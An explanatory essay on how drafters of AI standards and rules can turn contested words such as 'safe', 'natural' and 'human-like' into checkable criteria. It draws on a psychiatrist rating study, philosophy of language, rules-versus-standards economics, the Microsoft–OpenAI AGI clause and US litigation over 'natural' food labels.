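# Turning contested terms such as "safe", "natural" and "human-like" into usable criteria in AI standards

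## What goes wrong when a disputed word enters a standard

Standards, laws and company rules for AI systems contain words such as "safe", "natural", "human-like" and "unmodified". Before a system can go on sale, carry a label or reach the public, someone often has to decide whether one of these words fits it. That is difficult because the words are *contested terms*, which means that people dispute how to apply them because they hold different values or purposes, even when they agree on the facts. A *criterion* is a condition that a system must meet to pass an assessment, fall under a rule or be released. Anyone who writes a criterion around a contested term has to turn the term into something an assessor can check, and the check should still relate to the reason for choosing the word.

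### Three psychiatrists and one scoring guide

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI models' replies to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Two of these concerned safety directly, covering how severe a harm the reply might cause and how likely that harm was. Another, "boundaries", covered how clearly the reply set out the limits of an AI system. All three psychiatrists used the same rubric, which described each point on the scale, after spending 90 minutes together on practice examples.

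The psychiatrists still scored the same replies differently. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and Psychiatrist C gave 163 of those a 2. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores due to real differences between the replies. It was 0.087 for boundaries and no higher than 0.295 for any single quality. Researchers usually treat anything under 0.40 as poor. The raters disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least on replies about attention-deficit disorder.

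In interviews afterwards, Psychiatrist C said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A accepted replies that suggested professional help and were not presented as therapy. Both positions are defensible in psychiatry, but averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a score neither psychiatrist would defend.

The study was small, and all three raters had trained in the United States. Each scored every reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would have been. Still, Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, which does not look like carelessness. A difference in values convincingly explains the disagreement about boundaries. The interviews provide less evidence about qualities such as clinical correctness, where the ordinary difficulty of scoring may account for more of the disagreement.

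If the rubric's top marks had required an explicit reminder that the writer was an AI, the two psychiatrists would probably have given similar scores. But Psychiatrist A would have thought that the scores measured the wrong thing.

### Who writes the rules and what a verdict costs

How much such a disagreement matters depends on the type of document that contains the word. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a technical standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Committees of experts write these standards. Compliance is voluntary, but a company that fails to meet a standard may lose a certificate or a customer. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on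 AI standards, who reported that few companies adopt the international ones.

A government can make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it in a law. The European Union gives some standards a weaker legal effect. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For the EU AI Act, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards. A company may take another route, but then it has to show for itself that it complies. A committee's reading of a disputed word can therefore become the one that most companies follow in practice.

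A *release criterion* is a condition that a developer or an authority requires before an AI system becomes available. Developers write many of these criteria in their published safety frameworks. If a model fails one, the developer may hold it back, add safeguards or limit who can use it. A model can pass the developer's own criterion and still not meet legal requirements.

Roberts and Ziosi studied standards meant to make language models "fair", and their interviewees counted value-laden subjects among the hardest for standards bodies. Discrimination law differs from country to country, and there is no universal formula for fairness. To reach consensus under these conditions, a committee may well agree on wording that each member can interpret differently, which leaves the assessor to resolve the disagreement.

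### Four kinds of trouble

A word can be unclear in several ways, and fixing one may not fix another. In *Seeing sense*, a study of key words in law, Durant distinguishes polysemy (having several meanings), vagueness and contestability. Assessors of AI systems also lack a way to measure what such words describe.

"Safe" has several meanings. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that hold conflicting information about a person, defines a safe reply in high-risk cases as one that puts off harmful action until someone has verified the facts, or limits its advice to reversible steps that can do little harm. A model could pass that test and still fail the psychiatrists', because it could be cautious about a disputed medical record but clumsy with a suicidal user. A drafter can easily fix this ambiguity by stating which meaning applies or using two different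 words.

"Unmodified" is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI model is still unmodified after someone rounds the numbers inside it to save memory, or trains it for another hour on a company's own documents. A drafter can remove the vagueness by drawing a line, but needs a reason for where to draw it.

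The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* entry discusses an English case from 1951 that shows where such a reason can come from. It was an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put his chicken coop on iron wheels and towed it along a road with a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that one purpose of the rule was to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels were liable to damage them. The facts about the coop were not in dispute, and the court used the rule's purpose to decide whether it counted as a vehicle. This somewhat weakened the principle that criminal offences should be clear in advance. Whether a model is still "unmodified" after its numbers are rounded also depends on the purpose of the rule. The rounding could matter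 a great deal to someone relying on old safety tests, and hardly at all to someone settling who owns the model.

Adding a middle category only postpones the decision. Qwen3Guard, a program that classifies text for safety, has the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) explains that Qwen3Guard's users count "controversial" as unsafe under a strict setting and as safe under a lenient one.

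Standards often include "human-like" without a way to measure it. A drafter might define a synthetic voice as human-like if listeners cannot tell it from a recorded person. This definition is fairly clear, but nobody can apply it without knowing which listeners to use, how long the recordings should be and how many wrong guesses are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes borderline cases that no inquiry could settle from the far more common ones that are doubtful only under a particular method of inquiry. Doubts about the voice that come from an incomplete test are of the second kind, so a better test can remove them.

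The test also has to be the right one, because a method can give consistent results and still disagree with another method used for the same purpose. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared a benchmark's built-in scoring with the verdicts of a language model acting as judge, two methods that developers use interchangeably. Over 2,160 episodes of AI agents at work, the two methods gave the same verdict 56.2% of the time. When the judge was given the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

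Written instructions help judges agree. *Beyond Binary Labels* gave AI judges a separate rubric for each prompt, and pairs of judges then agreed in 93% to 95% of cases. Experts reviewed a sample of 252 rubrics and called 251 of them reasonable and usable. The consistency is strong, but "reasonable" is a low bar for a contested term because two different standards can both be reasonable, as Psychiatrist A's and Psychiatrist C's standards for boundaries were.

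People can disagree about whether something is "natural" even when the word's meaning and boundaries are clear and the relevant facts can be measured. Suppose a laboratory has edited a tomato plant's DNA. Two people agree on which letters changed and that the same change could have arisen by chance in a field. One calls the plant natural because of what it is, and the other refuses because of how it came about. A laboratory test cannot settle their disagreement, so someone with authority has to decide, unless the drafter can find a rule that both will accept without agreeing on whether the plant is natural.

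One rough way to tell these problems apart is to check whether each person uses the word consistently. When researchers asked people whether an elevator is a vehicle, they disagreed with each other and also contradicted themselves, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. That kind of inconsistency suggests the word is vague. If each person is consistent but they still disagree, it helps to explain the two meanings to them, because people who were only using the word in different senses will usually stop arguing.

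### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie set out to explain why people carry on arguing over some concepts. He compared two disagreements about a picture. If one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, both know what the words mean and one of them is wrong about the paint. If they disagree over whether it is a work of art, they may agree about everything on the canvas and differ over the proper use of "work of art". Gallie held that for some concepts the proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes", but that these disputes can be rational.

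His model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points, no judges and no end of season. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and the supporters of each call their own side "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. From this Gallie drew seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that to apply it is to credit something with a valued achievement.
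2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts in different orders without absurdity.
4. Changing circumstances can alter what the achievement consists in, and nobody can predict how.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their reasons.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
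7. The competition between them plausibly keeps that original achievement alive or improves it.

Gallie added two conditions, the original example and the benefit of competition, to distinguish a real dispute from a confusion in which two different ideas share a name. He also noted that such a concept is ambiguous at first and remains vague. A drafter who makes a vague boundary precise may therefore leave the main dispute unresolved.

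Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, reports that scholars generally accept Gallie's first four conditions but often drop the other three. Purely descriptive words such as "tree" and "water" cannot qualify as essentially contested, since no value is at stake in applying them. Van der Burg also repeats a complaint by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron that lawyers use Gallie's label for almost anything people argue about fiercely.

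"Safe" meets the four accepted conditions for an essentially contested concept. People use it as praise, it combines how severe a harm is, how likely it is and who suffers it, people rank these factors differently, and new technology keeps changing the dangers. It fits Gallie's full list less well, because nobody can point to an original example of safety that all sides accept. "Natural" qualifies when people use it to recommend a food, but not when it only describes an origin, as in "natural gas".

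"Human-like" does not qualify on its own, because people disagree about whether being human-like is an achievement. The maker of a voice assistant may want the quality, while a regulator worried about deception may want to forbid it. The word becomes a term of praise when a rule makes human performance the pass mark. "Unmodified" fails the first condition because it is descriptive. It can still be contested in the wider sense, since people with different purposes count different changes as modifications.

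The distinction has a practical use. Van der Burg discusses a proposal by Kenneth Ehrenberg, another legal philosopher, to split a complex concept into descriptive and evaluative parts, so that only the evaluative part remains contested. For "safe", engineers could estimate a risk and someone else could decide how much risk is acceptable. This is close to the approach of ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for people who write safety into standards. But the two parts can't always be separated. The third psychiatrist, B, worried about replies so cold that the user closes the chat and never asks for help again. Deciding whether that counts as harm requires a value judgment before anyone has estimated a risk.

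### Operational definitions

An *operational definition* states the test or procedure that decides whether a term applies in a given case. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that business and government cannot use adjectives like "safe" or "reliable" without one. His example was a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". The label doesn't specify whether half means half by weight, or at what humidity. It also leaves open whether all the wool can be in the bottom half of the blanket, how many pieces a tester should cut out, and how much they may vary. A training handbook, *Operational Definitions*, gives a definition in three parts. The criterion is that wool fibres make up half the weight and lie evenly through the blanket, the test is an analysis of samples, and the decision comes from comparing the test results with the criterion. This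 definition still omits the humidity and the number of samples.

The physicist P. W. Bridgman proposed an earlier, more radical version of this idea in 1927, when he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) entry calls this view drastic. A drafter does not need to go so far. The blanket test determines what a seller may print on a label, and people can still use "wool" to mean whatever they like. Similarly, two rules can define "safe" differently without either being wrong, as long as nobody assumes that a verdict under one holds under the other.

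In practice operational definitions take five forms. For a chatbot that answers people in distress, invented criteria for "safe" might look like this:

| Form | Criterion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted features | The chatbot only listens, gives crisis-line numbers and suggests seeing a doctor | Harmful replies that stay within the list |
| Numerical threshold | Clinicians rate fewer than 1 in 1,000 sampled replies as harmful | What clinicians should count as harmful |
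| Comparison with a reference case | The replies do no more harm than those of a trained crisis-line volunteer | Which volunteers, and how to measure the harm |
| Required process | Clinicians test the chatbot before release, and the developer corrects every failure they find | Whether the finished chatbot is safe |
| Judgement of a named body | A panel of psychiatrists approves the chatbot | Who sits on the panel |

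A *threshold* is the value at which a measured quantity changes the outcome, and a *reference case* is a known example against which an assessor compares a new one. Both depend on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality people care about, and on the test conditions. Deming quoted an airline's assurance that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asked how past tests could cover every future condition. His own rule was to have the engineers state the range of stresses in advance, and to treat the results as valid only within that range.

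A list is the easiest form to check and the quickest to go out of date. A required process suits a drafter who knows what careful work looks like but cannot yet measure the result. Handing the question to a named body avoids defining the term but makes the choice of members decisive. If the pass mark for boundaries had been 3, Psychiatrist A, whose scores ran from 3 to 5, would have passed all 360 replies, and Psychiatrist C would have failed at least 332.

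## Deciding whether to define the word, replace it or leave it open

A drafter can give the word an operational definition, leave it undefined and have assessors apply it case by case, or replace it with a statement of what the rule should achieve. The best choice depends largely on how often people will use the word and how much harm a wrong verdict does.

### Defining the word first

Without a shared test, similar systems get different verdicts. In Jafari and colleagues' study, a reply's score for boundaries depended heavily on which psychiatrist read it. The problem gets worse if developers can choose their assessor, because a developer who knew how the psychiatrists scored would hire the lenient Psychiatrist A rather than Psychiatrist C. Competitors would have to do the same or bear costs that the developer avoided. The word would come to mean whatever the most lenient recognised assessor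 accepted, although nobody had chosen that meaning.

A definition also affects what developers build. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of legal drafting, Kaplow (1992) argued that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily work out beforehand how it applies to them. An engineer who knows that a chatbot must give a crisis-line number whenever a user mentions suicide can build that in and test it. If the engineer knows only that replies must be "safe", they have to guess what an assessor will think a year later.

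But whoever defines the word has to settle the argument over its meaning before seeing most of the cases, and will get some wrong. A chatbot could meet the requirement by adding the crisis-line number to a reply so curt that the user closes the chat, as Psychiatrist B worried. A drafter who expects such mistakes may prefer to leave the word open, but the argument may then move to the courts, as it did with "natural" on US food labels.

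### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on a theory

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended leaving some questions open in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In one of his examples, a rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words their *open texture*, meaning that they have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones.

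Hart thought that careful drafting could not get rid of open texture, because drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully worked out what they want. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet. They had never considered how much quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment of a toy car, and they can choose more sensibly once somebody turns up with one. With a rigid definition, they have to choose in advance, when they know least about it. Similarly, a drafter who defined a safe chatbot in 2021 by the text of its replies would probably have missed the chatbots that now send payments and delete files.

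Hart thought every legal system had to balance people's need for rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official against the need to leave some questions open until an actual case comes up. He described two ways to do this. A legislature can require something as general as "safe systems" of work and have a specialist agency write the detailed rules for each industry, with no penalties until the agency has done so. Where situations vary too much for that, the law can require reasonable care and let courts judge afterwards. Britain's law on automated driving starts from a similarly open phrase, the "careful and competent" human driver.

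People who disagree about principles still have to decide doubtful cases. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how lawyers and judges do this by agreeing on a result and a narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, if a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine at once, one member of a review panel may object because only a doctor should give such advice, and another because the advice will probably cause harm. Both can fail the reply for the same recorded reason, that it told someone to stop a prescribed medicine. Sunstein considered such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect. A panel member who is outvoted on one reply does not have to give up their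 broader views on medicine.

When a standards committee adopts "fair" because each member can interpret it differently, the members agree on the word but disagree about which cases it covers. They could instead collect a few hundred real examples, publish the ones everyone agrees on with a short reason for each, and leave the disputed ones for later.

This only works if people agree about the cases. Psychiatrists A and C were already scoring particular replies when they disagreed about boundaries, so moving from theory to cases would not have helped them much. Agreed cases also give developers limited guidance. Because the recorded reasons are narrow, a developer may not be able to predict from them how a new kind of reply will be judged.

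### Taking the word out

Some arguments disappear when people stop using the disputed word. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on whether "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, which he does, or being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, which he does not. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about, because they already agree about where the man and the squirrel went.

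Most disputed words are harder to split into clear meanings. Chalmers therefore proposes a "method of elimination" that does not require anyone to analyse the word:

1. Ban the word, and preferably its undisputed synonyms too.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough test, if they came to agree that this sentence was true, or that it was false, they should then agree about the original question as well.
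3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

Suppose two reviewers disagree about whether a chatbot for people in distress is safe. If they restate their disagreement without the words "safe" or "harmless", they might find that one expects the chatbot to delay treatment for many users and the other expects it to do so for very few. A trial could help to answer that factual question. Or they might agree on the number of delays but disagree about whether the comfort other users get justifies them, which is a question of values. They might also agree on the predictions and on what the developer should do next, and differ only because one of them never calls anything "safe" if it carries any risk. In that case they can drop the word and write down what the developer should do.

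When two sides define a word differently, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own name, such as "safe-1" and "safe-2". Safe-1 might mean that a chatbot withholds risky advice until someone has verified the facts, and safe-2 might mean that clinicians rate its replies as unlikely to cause severe harm. Reviewers can then ask whether a chatbot must be safe-1, safe-2 or both before release. If they agree on both, the rule can include both requirements without defining "safe".

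Banning a word from discussion can also expose false agreement. Chalmers notes that people sometimes accept the same sentence only because they understand a word in it differently. A committee could discuss a fairness requirement without using the word "fair" before voting on it, to find out whether its members agree on what it requires.

Elimination has limits, some of which Chalmers points out himself. Whether someone has broken a law or kept a contract depends on what its words mean, so people cannot ignore those meanings. An assessor applying an existing rule therefore has to interpret a word that the drafter of a new rule could drop. Some words, such as Chalmers's examples "torture" and "terrorism", also influence people however they are defined. Leaving "safe" out of a rule will not stop a company from advertising its chatbot as safe once the chatbot meets the rule.

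A few concepts may be so basic that nobody can restate a dispute about them in other words. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". If its speakers banned that word, they would still disagree about morality but have no way to express it. English has many more moral words, and he thinks such cases are rare. Still, reviewers who replace "safe" with a number will probably argue about whether the number is acceptable, and "acceptable" may be hard to replace. Replacing a word can separate the value judgment from the facts, but someone still has to make that judgment.

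### How many cases justify a definition

Kaplow compared laws by when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour before anyone drives, whereas a court applying a ban on "excessive" speed decides what counts as excessive afterwards. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the ban a standard. Because a technical standard can contain either kind of provision, "fixed test" and "open word" are clearer names here.

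A fixed test usually costs more to write than an open word, because someone has to study the subject first. The authority pays for that work once, and the test then saves money each time it is used, because developers don't have to predict what the word will mean and assessors don't have to work it out. A fixed test is therefore cheaper overall if it is used often enough.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an authority has to approve chatbots for people in distress. Experts would charge €300,000 to develop a fixed test, and running it would cost €2,000 per chatbot. The authority could instead require the chatbots to be "safe", spend €20,000 on short guidance and pay a panel of psychiatrists €16,000 per chatbot to examine them.

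| Chatbots assessed | Total cost with a fixed test | Total cost with an open word |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €310,000 | €100,000 |
| 20 | €340,000 | €340,000 |
| 100 | €500,000 | €1,620,000 |

The fixed test costs €280,000 more to write and saves €14,000 on each chatbot, so the two options cost the same at 20 chatbots (280,000 ÷ 14,000). This assumes the chatbots are similar enough to share a test. If the 20 include a companion for children and a tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency, the authority may need three tests, and leaving the word open may still be cheaper.

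People also use a rule when planning products that never reach an assessor. Suppose 100 developers consider making such a chatbot and only ten submit one. If each of the 100 would spend €500 checking its plans against the fixed test, but €4,000 on advice about what the panel will think, the test saves them €350,000 in total, which is already more than the extra cost of writing it.

Wrong verdicts change the calculation again. Suppose the fixed test gives the wrong answer for 10% of chatbots and the panel for 4%, and each error does €50,000 of damage. Errors then add €5,000 per chatbot to the cost of the test and €2,000 to the cost of the panel. The test's saving per chatbot falls from €14,000 to €11,000, and the authority needs to assess 26 chatbots before the test is cheaper. If an error does more than about €233,000 of damage, the panel is cheaper however many chatbots there are. This result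 depends on the panel making fewer mistakes than the test, which a drafter should not take for granted given how much three psychiatrists can disagree.

A fixed test that makes many mistakes may just be too simple. Kaplow treated the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from when someone decides its content. A test that passes curt replies with a crisis-line number at the end could also include a requirement about tone and still be a fixed test. A word left open can also gain a fixed test gradually, if the panel publishes its reasons and follows them in later cases. The authority then does the work of defining the word one case at a time, which suits a new technology, when nobody yet knows which cases will be common.

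This kind of calculation works less well for contested terms than for ordinary technical questions because it assumes that enough spending on research will reveal what a rule should say. More research would help an authority find out how often a chatbot gives harmful advice, but it would not settle for Psychiatrists A and C whether a reply needs an explicit reminder that it came from an AI. Until someone decides that, nobody can count the errors that the test or the panel makes.

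### When the test becomes the meaning

A drafter who chooses a fixed test has to decide how much authority to give it. Percy Bridgman gave tests complete authority by identifying each concept with the operations used to measure it. He was reacting to Albert Einstein's theory of relativity, which surprised physicists who had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how anyone would check, and found that observers moving relative to each other can get different answers. Bridgman concluded that physicists had applied an everyday concept in conditions where no one had tested it, and that his approach would have prevented the mistake.

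People measure the length of a table by laying a rod along it, but they have to use light and geometry to measure the distance to a star. Bridgman held that these different operations define two concepts, which strictly speaking should have two names. Physicists could call both "length" because the results agree wherever both methods work, but he thought they should remember that this agreement was a discovery and might fail somewhere.

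The main objection is that this leaves far too many concepts and no way to criticise a test. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer would measure two different things. If one gave absurd readings, nobody could call it wrong, because its readings would define its own kind of temperature. Nobody could improve a thermometer either, since a new design would only introduce another concept. But scientists do reject some instruments as inaccurate, so they must have an idea of temperature that goes beyond any single instrument.

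The same objection applies to tests of AI. The benchmark scoring and the AI judge in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* often gave different verdicts on the same episode. On Bridgman's view, the two methods measure different kinds of success and both are right. But a customer whose agent has deleted the wrong files wants to know which verdict was wrong, and that question only makes sense if success means something apart from either method.

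A drafter can still follow much of Bridgman's advice. A chatbot's certificate can name the test and its version, for example "passed the 2026 crisis-reply test", so readers do not assume the chatbot is safe in every sense. If two laboratories use different tests for the same word, they can run both on the same systems and publish how often the results agree. Before developers use a test on a new kind of system, someone can check that it still works there. To avoid the objection, the drafter should write the rule's purpose next to the test. If a chatbot passes and people then come to harm in the way the rule was meant to prevent, the authority can say the test failed and replace it.

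### Giving the decision to a panel

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included a contested term: *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can match or beat people across most kinds of work. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Under the agreement, it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened.

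Microsoft and OpenAI started by defining AGI in their 2019 contract as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news item about exhibits in the Musk v. Altman trial. An assessor would struggle to apply this definition because it is unclear whether "most" work means most occupations, hours or wages, and whether the system has to outperform an average worker or the best one.

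The next definition was easier to check. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a press report about a 2023 agreement between the two companies. The agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total. Accountants could check much of this, although "able to generate" requires a forecast. But profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence, because a company might earn $100 billion from a fairly limited system with a billion users, while a far more capable system could lose money.

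On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that the companies would now require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision, and would include models developed after AGI.

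A panel was a reasonable choice in some ways. The companies expected to need only one verdict, so the expense of an elaborate test would have been hard to justify. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, so neither could credibly decide alone. The 2030 date limited the harm a wrong verdict about the research rights could do.

But choosing a panel does not settle what its members should look for. About a week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reported that the companies had published no definition, no criteria and no names. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

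The Decoder was right that outsiders had no way to judge the process, but the panel might have had a definition to work from. On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed, which implies that they had agreed on a definition privately. That could have been enough to settle a dispute between the two signatories, but it would have given everyone else little reason to accept that AGI had arrived.

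Two months later the companies changed the agreement again. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison took this to mean the clause was dead, and Foley (2026) concluded the same in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are probably right, because the payments now end at a set date or cap whether or not AGI has been reached.

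In effect the companies did what Chalmers recommends. They needed to know how long OpenAI would go on paying, and they could answer that without the word "AGI". But the word had once also served to keep technology that counted as AGI out of the deal. Willison quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. An end date cannot exclude AGI, which might arrive before that date. The companies had already given up much of this protection in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI. Drafters who want to replace a word should first list everything that depends on it, so that they don't drop one of its purposes by accident.

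### Questions for the drafter

A drafter can work through the following questions in order. The first is cheap to answer and sometimes makes the others unnecessary.

1. **Does the rule need the word?** Try to state each purpose of the rule without it. If a date, a number or a description of the system's behaviour covers them all, use that. If a law or contract already contains the word, or the public will rely on it, keep it and go on.

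2. **How many similar cases will there be?** Count the developers who will plan around the rule as well as the systems that someone will assess. For a handful of cases, or cases with little in common, leave the word open and have assessors publish their reasons. For hundreds of similar ones, pay for a fixed test.

3. **How costly is an error in each direction?** If an authority approves a dangerous chatbot, someone may die. If it rejects a good one, people in distress lose a source of help. Estimate both, and let doubtful cases fall on the side where a mistake does less harm. Where mistakes are very costly, people may need to review borderline results even if a fixed test handles the rest.

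4. **Who will apply the word?** Developers who assess their own products have a reason to choose the easiest reading, so they need a fixed test. Independent specialists can work with an open word if they compare their verdicts regularly. For a panel, the rule should state who appoints the members, who can bring a case and what the panel has to publish.

5. **Is the dispute about facts or values?** Chalmers's method helps to separate them. If people disagree about facts, pay for better measurement. If they disagree about values, leave the choice to a body with the authority to make it, such as a legislature or a regulator. When there are also many cases, that body can make the choice once and openly, and engineers can then build a fixed test around it. If it cannot reach a decision, the drafter can still publish the cases on which everyone agrees and send the others to a panel.

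## What happened when "natural" was left undefined on food labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the labels on most food apart from meat and poultry. It has considered defining "natural" more than once but has never done so. Federal law already forbids false or misleading labels, so the agency could leave the word undefined and act against deceptive uses one at a time. By 2015 the word appeared on nearly $40.7 billion worth of US food, according to a newspaper estimate repeated by Fortune (2015).

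### An informal policy and four petitions

In the mid-1970s, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, set out to define a natural food as one with no artificial ingredients and only minimal processing. It gave up in 1983 because, according to Fortune, tracking the claims had become too unwieldy. Congress later told the FDA to define some label terms, such as "light", but did not include "natural", according to *The Natural Aversion* (2012).

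In 1991, companies were using "natural" on food labels to mean a variety of things, and there was evidence that shoppers found many of these uses uninformative. The FDA asked the public whether it should define the word or forbid it, as it recounts in the Federal Register notice *Use of the Term “Natural” in the Labeling of Human Food Products* (2015). Many people replied, but in 1993 the FDA said that none of them had given it "a specific direction to follow", and it kept an informal policy instead. Under this policy, a food counts as natural if it contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people would not normally expect to find in it. Added colour counts as artificial whatever its source, so lemonade tinted pink with beet juice does not qualify.

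The FDA's policy on "natural" labels covers only what is in the food. Synthetic vitamin D disqualifies a product, but vitamin D from salmon or egg yolks does not. The FDA did not design the policy to cover genetic engineering, pesticides or the treatment of animals, and did not explicitly address pasteurisation or irradiation. It also did not consider whether "natural" should imply any health benefit.

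Four petitions then asked the agency to go further. The Sugar Association, whose members compete with the makers of high-fructose corn syrup, wanted the FDA to adopt the definition used for meat, which also restricts processing. Sara Lee, a food company, wanted the FDA to agree on a single policy with the officials who regulate meat labels. In March 2014 the Grocery Manufacturers Association asked for a rule that ingredients from biotechnology do not by themselves make a "natural" claim misleading. Seven months later Consumers Union, the group behind *Consumer Reports*, asked the FDA to ban the word from food labels. The petitioners could have agreed on what a product contained and still wanted different rules for labeling it.

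Federal courts also sought a definition from the FDA. In 2010, several of them paused lawsuits for six months in the hope of getting one, according to Nutritional Outlook. The lawsuits were over "natural" drinks containing corn syrup. The FDA declined to define the term. Three more federal judges then asked whether food with genetically engineered ingredients could be called natural, and in January 2014 the agency declined again. It told them that any change of policy would probably need a public process and the involvement of other departments. According to Crowell & Moring's *'Natural' Claims*, the agency had long held that "natural" is hard to define from the standpoint of food science.

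In November 2015 the FDA asked the public whether and how it should define "natural", and how it should decide when a label may use the word. Comments closed in May 2016. More than ten years later, the FDA's *Use of the Term Natural on Food Labeling* still describes the informal policy and says the agency has not begun to write a formal definition.

### The reasonable consumer

Shoppers cannot sue under federal food law, but they can sue under state laws against deceptive selling. In 2009 a federal appeals court let such a case against the drinks company Snapple go ahead, because the FDA's informal policy on "natural" did not have the force of law and so could not override state law. Lawyers could then bring *class actions*, in which a few buyers sue on behalf of everyone who bought the product.

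In these cases courts generally apply a *reasonable consumer* test. They ask whether a significant share of shoppers, acting reasonably, would probably be misled by the label. The judge has to decide only what buyers are likely to believe when they read "natural", not what the word means. A survey can help to answer that factual question, but judges often rule on whether a belief is plausible before anyone has produced one.

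Courts have treated lawsuits over "natural" labels differently. In 2008 an appeals court revived a lawsuit over Gerber's fruit snacks for toddlers, which a lower court had dismissed. The package showed various fruits and promised "all natural ingredients", but the main ingredients were corn syrup and sugar. The appeals court reasoned that parents should not have to check the small print on the side of a box to correct what the front suggests. In 2013 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over Nestlé's "All Natural" filled pasta, which contained additives such as xanthan gum, because reasonable shoppers know that filled pasta is manufactured. Both decisions are sensible, but a company labelling a fruit-filled pastry, for example, would struggle to predict from them how a court would rule on its label.

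Outcomes were even harder to predict for genetically modified ingredients, because the FDA's policy had never covered them. In 2013 PepsiCo agreed to pay $9 million to settle claims about its Naked Juice drinks, which it had labelled "All Natural" and free of genetically modified ingredients. Buyers sued ConAgra from 2011 over Wesson cooking oil, which was labelled "100% Natural" although it came from genetically modified crops. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a settlement that would have given the buyers less than $1 million and their lawyers almost $7 million. ConAgra had also agreed in the settlement to stop using the phrase, but it had already sold the Wesson brand.

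Norton Rose Fulbright's *The debate over the appropriate use of natural in food labelling continues* calls the FDA's policy "woefully inadequate" for settling such disputes. Law firms on both sides earn money from this uncertainty, but the judges who kept asking the FDA for help evidently found the policy inadequate too.

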